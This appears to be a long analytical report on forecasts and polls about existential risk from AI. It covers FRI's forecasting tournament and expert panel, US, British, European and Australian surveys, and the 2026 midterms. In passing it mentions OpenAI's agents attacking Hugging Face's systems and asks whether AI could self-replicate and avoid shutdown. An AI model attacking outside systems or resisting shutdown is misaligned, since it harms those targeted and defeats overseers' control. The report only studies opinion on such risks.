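Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, so a permanent dictatorship over a rich and populous world would not count.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to policy responses to AI rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react.

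Participants also looked for "cruxes", the questions answerable by 2030 that would most change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

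Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% but sees a 20% chance of evidence by 2030 that would raise her estimate to 1%. Her estimate today should then be at least 0.2%, which is 20% of 1%. If her estimates are consistent, she can't believe the risk is tiny and also expect to be convinced otherwise soon, although events may still surprise her.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of AI seeking power, or to new lethal technologies. The concerned participants cared more about whether research on aligning AI was succeeding. The Hugging Face attack is much closer to a real demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023. It doesn't settle the METR question, because breaking into a company's systems is different from surviving an attempted shutdown.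 It would be useful to ask the same 22 people again.

### Why they still disagreed

Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues don't think the participants misunderstood each other. The main dispute also wasn't about whether powerful AI is coming, since both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI will beat humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

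The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would happen and how fast. The sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and expected society to respond to danger. The median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

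The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, and more detail about AI models cannot show which one fits. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a bad way to predict anything.

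FRI chose people for their disagreement, so the small sample can't show how common either view is. But people who give a low probability may still take the risk seriously. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. That seems right for research and testing, but much less clearly right for a halt to AI development.

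### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which conducts monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, but the project is more like a repeated survey than a tournament.

FRI wrongly reported in an early result that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) report, as a critic called it, was that panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. A panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that progress would not be rapid. FRI corrected the report, according to comments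 on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its definition, a commercial system must outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

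The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century, a condition that headlines giving only the date leave out. They put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. They also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall. A government that plans only for 2050 would be ignoring the chance that it has much less time.

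FRI put a different question, about how important AI will be by 2040, to the same people twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What the forecasters got wrong

The same update shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

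In an earlier round in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still too low, but the percentages make the error look bigger than it was.

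The 2022 tournament is better evidence because the outcomes of more of its questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) assesses 38 of those questions. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

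The four AI results are weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because all four came from the same surge in language models and so are closer to one surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. People with better short-range scores were about as worried about existential risk as people with worse ones.

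### What the error implies about extinction

AI can cause extinction only if someone builds a sufficiently powerful system and that system then kills everybody. Underestimating AI test scores mainly affects forecasts of the first step. The sceptics of 2023 already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, and raising that to 100% would only move their estimate of extinction risk from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

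Faster progress could also make the second part more likely, by leaving less time to prepare. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert put the chance of AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts are for catastrophe rather than extinction, but they support the same point.

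So the error is a reason to think the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are somewhat too low. It isn't enough to conclude that they are too low by a factor of ten, or that the superforecasters should adopt the AI experts' figure. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was still well below the AI experts' 6%.

Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to make governments act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So, as with AI Impacts' respondents, a panelist's low estimate may already assume that governments will act.

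### Why a good record may not carry over

Most of the evidence that some people are good at forecasting comes from political questions resolved within two years. In one large comparison involving superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts still did better than simple historical averages on some questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than over short periods. When the tournament began, 2100 was 78 years away.

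On the tournament's resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Both rules would have correctly predicted human survival in every year so far, but they would also predict it in the year before an extinction.

Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave it 97%. These figures are so close that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly settle which was right. Someone who now thinks the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then raise her confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only 50.7%.

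Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but it rewards people for knowing what others think, and the others may be wrong. In 2022 the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median estimate of 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates. Hadshar notes that this may just be because superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

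More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will be the first evidence of how accurately the same people forecast over eight years instead of two or three.

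## Opinion polls in the United States

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI. They asked what would happen if machines became better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant work. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

Pollsters in 2026 asked about extinction in quite different ways, so the 12% figure can't serve as the start of a trend. The two 2023 results for the "global priority" statement don't show a trend either, because one poll surveyed all adults and the other surveyed only voters.

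### Whether worry has grown

Pollsters have also asked some broader questions about AI repeatedly over the years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed since, at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, 68% of Americans were worried about increased use of AI in 2023 and 73% in 2026 (Lange and Rozen, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

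In Quinnipiac University's polling, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The different answer options may explain why Quinnipiac's figure rose and Pew's didn't. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Quinnipiac asked them to choose between harm and good, so people who moved from mildly hopeful to mildly worried would change its figures.

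In September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had not risen since March, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but that change could be due to chance. Americans were already gloomy about AI before the summer. None of these questions was about extinction, so fear of it could have grown without changing the answers much.

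### Six polls in a month

Six polling teams surveyed Americans between 13 September and 13 October 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the results of an AP-NORC poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* presents those of a poll by ABC News and its partners. Both polls used panels that recruit their members at random, so people can't join just because they have strong views.

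Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers an online poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers an online Reuters/Ipsos poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) uses polling by YouGov. The table paraphrases one main question from each poll.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Adults | Question | Result |
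|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
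| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

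Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the 33% who told ABC that the risk of extinction was high. The two results are compatible. The 73% combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and people often worry about things they think are unlikely. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could tell Quinnipiac they are very concerned and tell ABC that the risk isn't high. Something can also threaten human survival without causing extinction, as nuclear weapons have for decades.

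How Politico's results compare with other polls depends on which answers one counts. "Almost certain" and "significant" add up to 37%, close to ABC's figure. Including "moderate" brings the total to 63%, which is nearer to Quinnipiac's.

Many of the 17% who said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity may have been expressing strong dislike or alarm rather than a considered forecast, since few people plan their lives as though they believed this. The surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem.

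### Where extinction ranks

Extinction came last among the AI risks that ABC reports. The share of people calling each one a high risk was:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

People rated each risk separately, so the order shows how great they think each danger is, not which one they most want governments to deal with. Someone who thinks heavy job losses are nearly certain and extinction is unlikely might still put preventing extinction first, because extinction would be so much worse. But the results are evidence against the idea that most Americans see extinction as the most likely result of AI.

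When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose between two concerns, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse is one of the two main routes to an existential catastrophe, and someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus would have chosen it. The result therefore doesn't show that people cared more about everyday harms than about catastrophe. It is better evidence that they would want safeguards against misuse included in any programme on AI risk.

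When AP-NORC asked adults about the government's aims for AI, about eight in ten said keeping it under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The support for human control is encouraging for people who want action on loss of control, although hardly anyone would oppose it when a pollster asks without mentioning any tradeoff. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

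When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the US, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar split in a Fox News poll from the previous December. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The two questions were worded differently, so the results can't show a trend, but most voters already favoured caution before the attack on Hugging Face.

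These questions measure relative priorities, but not how much of a lead Americans would give up. If the pollsters had told respondents that China would build superintelligence first, more would probably have chosen speed.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. AP-NORC's results suggest that most people wouldn't see slower development as a drawback, since 64% already thought AI was developing too fast. A better test of support would ask people to give up something they want, such as lower taxes or an earlier cure for a disease.

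The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) makes a similar case for mandatory safety and security standards, reporting that voters in June chose them over every alternative offered. The Institute is an advocacy group, and its choice of alternatives could have affected the result, but the result agrees with Quinnipiac's.

Chapman University ranks Americans' fears of all kinds. In 2026, AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Fears about AI's effects on the environment, jobs and personal relationships were also in or near the top 25. Marketplace lists no fear of extinction by AI. Chapman collected its data in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack and the autumn warnings.

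### Slowing down and stopping

A Quinnipiac University poll offered respondents four views of what AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Politico got more support for a halt by offering only two main choices. In its poll, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Some people who chose the pause would presumably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. So the gap between 48% and 30% isn't good evidence that support for a halt fell in September.

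The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, asked about both policies in an earlier survey. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody proves the technology safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have supported both, and legislators can't tell from such answers which bill to write. Perhaps respondents cared less about the exact policy than about showing that they wanted more caution.

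The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to stop until safety could be evaluated, which might take months or decades. Their answer also doesn't show support for the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want. Some of them might be content with the independent tests that many people who want a slowdown also support.

### Party and age

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and the others are for Democrats and Republicans.

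| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (ABC) | 80% | 54% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% |
| Development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% |

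Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes a slowdown, so some Republicans may be answering partly out of loyalty to him. That would help explain why the gap between the parties is widest on regulation and pace, where supporting tighter rules or a slowdown means disagreeing with his policy. It would also explain why Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control, which people can support without criticising Trump. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported no gap on the most extreme answer, with 17% of each group of voters thinking AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

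Slightly more than half of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little. A Republican in Congress who votes for AI rules might anger the president without going against most of the party's supporters.

Young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). ABC found that 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. These figures concern AI in general, so they don't show that young people are more afraid of extinction.

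The age gap is odd because young adults have taken up AI readily, and Marketplace reports from the Chapman survey that heavy users worry less. Both findings could be true if young people who use AI a lot worry less than other young people, while the whole age group has more to fear from losing entry-level jobs. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, with a particularly clear drop among those aged 18 to 29.

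### Whom people trust

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% said they had a lot. But in the Politico poll, about half thought that company leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can distrust these leaders and still think they are sincere, as Karpf's comments on Amodei showed.

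AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In ABC's poll, these shares were 26%, 19% and 49%. The difference may come from the answer options, because nearly two in ten people in AP-NORC's poll trusted both parties equally. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, as did 30% in ABC's.

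Support for regulating AI doesn't easily translate into support for a particular regulator. Two-thirds of Americans told ABC that the federal government wasn't doing enough, but about half of the public trusted neither of the parties that would have to write the law. When asked in 2025 who should decide how advanced AI develops, people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute. Technology companies came fourth. Quinnipiac's question about independent standards may have drawn support partly because it didn't mention a party or a company.

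### How much the issue matters to voters

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Of those polled, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

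These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Another 4% named AI without expecting extinction, or about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares very approximate, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to name it as a top issue.

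The result is a good reason not to treat a stated belief in extinction as a sign of political commitment. But it doesn't show that these respondents "don't care", as the title puts it. They could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living first whatever she thinks about AI. She may also doubt that her vote can affect what AI companies do.

More people choose AI when polls offer longer lists of issues, but it still doesn't rank near the top. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC survey from 8 to 12 October, 35% of adults counted AI among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. Pew's 44%, from its list of sixteen issues, fits the same pattern.

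The AP Voter Poll at the November elections asked voters which issue facing the country was most important. About four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

Jain thinks this could change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The comparison is plausible, but it depends on how directly an event affects people. The Hugging Face attack, which came after his poll, was serious, but few voters lost anything because of it.

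### The November 2026 midterms

Before the midterm elections, nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). However, the question covered only AI, while real candidates also have views on prices, immigration and Iran.

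In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than help it. Only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor.

Even that quarter may not have been thinking about dangerous AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. The AP and NBC figures are close enough that they may come from similar questions. Voters could have chosen "crucial" because they were worried about either their electricity bills or superintelligence.

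Opposition to data centres was strong. Voters approved 40 of 41 related ballot measures, including an outright ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). (One of the 40, in Kansas, banned a type of battery storage.) Quinnipiac found that opposition to a data centre in people's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September.

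The survey researchers who wrote the article in The Conversation had asked 1,000 adults in August about data centres and let opponents explain themselves in their own words. They report these reasons:

- harm to the environment: 28%
- a worse quality of life, for instance because of noise: 15%
- broad distrust of AI and the industry: 13%
- higher utility bills: 10%

At most, some of the 13% were motivated by fear of extinction. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale, which could refer to almost any kind of harm. Quinnipiac found similar results in March, when people mainly gave electricity costs and water use as reasons for opposing data centers (Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026)).

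The opposition extends beyond people's own communities. In ABC's poll, 72% opposed a data centre in their own community and 66% opposed building new ones anywhere in the US. The second figure should be much lower if people objected only to noise next door. Some may have worried about power prices, which can rise across a region, and others may have disliked AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to it.

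It is harder to say whether data centres changed who won. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed them planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But some people may have come to oppose data centres because candidates they already liked opposed them. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre near them, but CBS News found that they still mostly voted Republican.

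The individual races are no clearer. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had himself said the state would stop issuing permits. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked tax breaks for data centre developers and won a Senate seat. Both were Democrats in a year when voters were unhappy with Trump over prices, tariffs and the war with Iran. CBS News (2026) attributed the Democratic victory to those issues and to views of Trump's immigration policy, and did not mention AI.

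Data centres may have changed some votes, but there is no good evidence that fear of extinction or loss of control changed many. An exit poll could test this by asking voters separately about local data centres, jobs and loss of control, and then asking those who had considered switching parties which of these affected their choice. Until a poll does this, members of Congress have a much clearer electoral reason to oppose a new data centre than to vote for safety tests on the models that companies would train there.

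## Other countries, public deliberation and question wording

When Public First polled Americans for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, it put the same questions to more than 2,000 adults in each of Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany. Worry about AI destroying humanity was common in all six countries. Surveys with other questions about AI suggest that opinion in continental Europe is less settled than these results imply.

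### Six countries in three days

More than half of adults in every country surveyed saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would "destroy humanity", according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Nearly two-thirds did in the US, France, the UK and Canada. The share who wanted to pause development because AI is already good enough ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue.

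Americans differed from people in the other countries mainly in how many gave the most extreme answer. A Ukrainian report on the poll, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, says that 12% of people across the six countries thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. The American figure was 17%, so the other five countries must average about 11%.

The party divide was also clearer in the US than in Europe or Canada, and it seems to be recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this possibility in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. American politics is a more likely cause than a natural tendency of the left to worry about AI, which should have produced a gap in 2023 and in other countries too.

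In several countries, the most common view was that falling behind other countries in AI is acceptable if it makes development safer. But nearly half of Trump voters thought the US shouldn't give way to other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. The European Union has almost no companies building frontier AI, so a German who accepts falling behind gives up much less than an American would.

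*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that in a nine-country survey by Mandate, only 35% of continental Europeans said AI already harms society, compared with 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Many Germans with no firm opinion of AI may still have chosen "moderate risk" when Politico's poll offered it. Timing may also matter, because Dessewffy's article came out just before Amodei called for a slower pace.

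Politico's poll didn't include China or India, where about a third of the world's people live, so it is little help in judging whether people in the countries that would have to sign a treaty would support one.

### Britain's longer record

In 2016 YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% picked robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden jump in that share after the statement on extinction risk. Rethink Priorities (2024) puts YouGov's 2023 figure for AI at about 17%, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change.

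Such rankings follow the news. YouGov found that 43% of Britons picked nuclear war in January 2022 and 61% did after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares for other causes barely changed. That was a sensible reaction, because the invasion made nuclear war more likely. But AI's share could likewise fall again if the headlines change, even if the technology becomes more dangerous.

YouGov has also asked whether the government should make contingency plans for each threat, which is closer to asking about priorities, although people can ask for plans for every threat. In 2022, 57% wanted plans for asteroid strikes and 72% wanted plans in case the bees died out, although only 16% thought the loss of bees a likely cause of extinction. People clearly don't have to think a disaster likely to want the government to prepare for it. Only 27% wanted plans for robots or AI in 2016, but YouGov found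 that support for these plans had since grown more than for any other threat.

More recent British polls find about as much concern as American ones. In December 2025, 75% of 1,287 UK adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, including 29% who were "very" concerned. When Quinnipiac asked Americans a similar question in September 2026, 73% were concerned, including 38% who were "very" concerned. The larger share of "very" concerned Americans could reflect a difference between the countries, or it could reflect the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that came between the two polls.

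Opinium polled Britons after the September warnings. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. On the most powerful systems, 37% wanted a pause until stronger safeguards exist and 18% wanted development to stop altogether. The combined 55% is close to the 51% of Britons who chose a pause in Politico's poll. Almost one in four also reported changing their behaviour, saying they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Most of them had only cut down, and people don't always report their habits accurately.

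The British survey with the best method has little bearing on extinction. In November 2024, the research centre NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK residents for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, using a randomly recruited panel (NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The sample included groups that surveys often miss, such as people with low incomes or few digital skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. NatCen found this view across the political spectrum. But the survey was built around eight specific uses of AI, including mental health chatbots, so people who wanted regulation may never have thought about superintelligence.

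The American pattern of wide concern and low salience also holds in Britain. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that, as the AI Safety Summit met in November 2023, only 18% of Britons said AI made them think first of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. When the ONS, the national statistics office, asked adults in Great Britain in June 2026 about the issues facing the country, they most often cited the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%).

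### Australia

In the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), conducted in early 2024, about 80% of Australian respondents agreed with a version of the "global priority" statement, which says that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll of Americans, 59% agreed.

About one in three of the same Australians thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and respondents judged nuclear war and climate change to be more likely causes. So a large share of those who agreed with the statement must have thought extinction from AI fairly unlikely. That view is coherent, and most of the superforecasters held it in 2022.

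In a text-message poll of 1,413 Australians in October 2025, a lower share, one in four, believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades (Roy Morgan, 2025). If respondents took the questions literally, more people should accept that a risk exists than that the outcome is moderately likely. The shorter period probably explains some of the difference, and the two surveys reached people in different ways. As in the surveys of AI researchers, many respondents may have been expressing a general level of worry.

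In SARA's 2025 round, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying (University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026)). The university contrasts this with expert assessments that put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. That multiple is only as reliable as the experts' guesses. The 94% is also hard to use, since few people would accept a technology less safe than flying without being told what they would give up for the extra safety.

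### The People's Panel on AI

Most people who answer these polls have a few seconds to think about the question, but a panel of twelve members of the public had most of a week during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, organised the panel. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, chose the members at random to be broadly representative, and professional facilitators guided their discussions (Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023)).

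Existential risk was a side topic for the panel. Members spent much of their time at the AI Fringe, a series of public events meant to go beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI safety (AI Fringe). On 2 November, they attended sessions on AI and work, then watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, where the working groups reported their conclusions (Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023)). Most of the summit's roundtables on risk had covered dangers close to existential ones, so members would have heard about these from officials and scientists. They also questioned a panel of experts.

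The next day they presented their recommendations. The first was for a global governing body for AI with citizens among its members (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). This is the demand for international coordination, a much bigger request than more research.

The panel's support for a global regulator doesn't show that ordinary people would want one once they learn about extinction risk, because twelve people are too few to represent a country, however carefully they are selected. People may also want an international body for other reasons. At least one participant in Ipsos MORI's 2016 dialogue asked for one after discussing only everyday uses of AI, because data crosses borders. The panel's organisers campaign for public involvement, which may explain the proposal to include citizens as members of the regulator, though the panel may well have reached that idea by itself.

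A larger exercise could test whether learning about existential risk from AI changes people's views. Organisers would recruit several hundred people, survey them all, and invite a random half to spend a weekend hearing from experts on both sides, such as Hubinger and LeCun. They would then survey everyone again. If only those who attended had changed their minds, the weekend would be the likely cause. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether informed people would give existential risk higher or lower priority.

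### What wording does to an answer

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. The cleanest way to measure the effect of framing is to randomly assign respondents in the same survey to different wordings.

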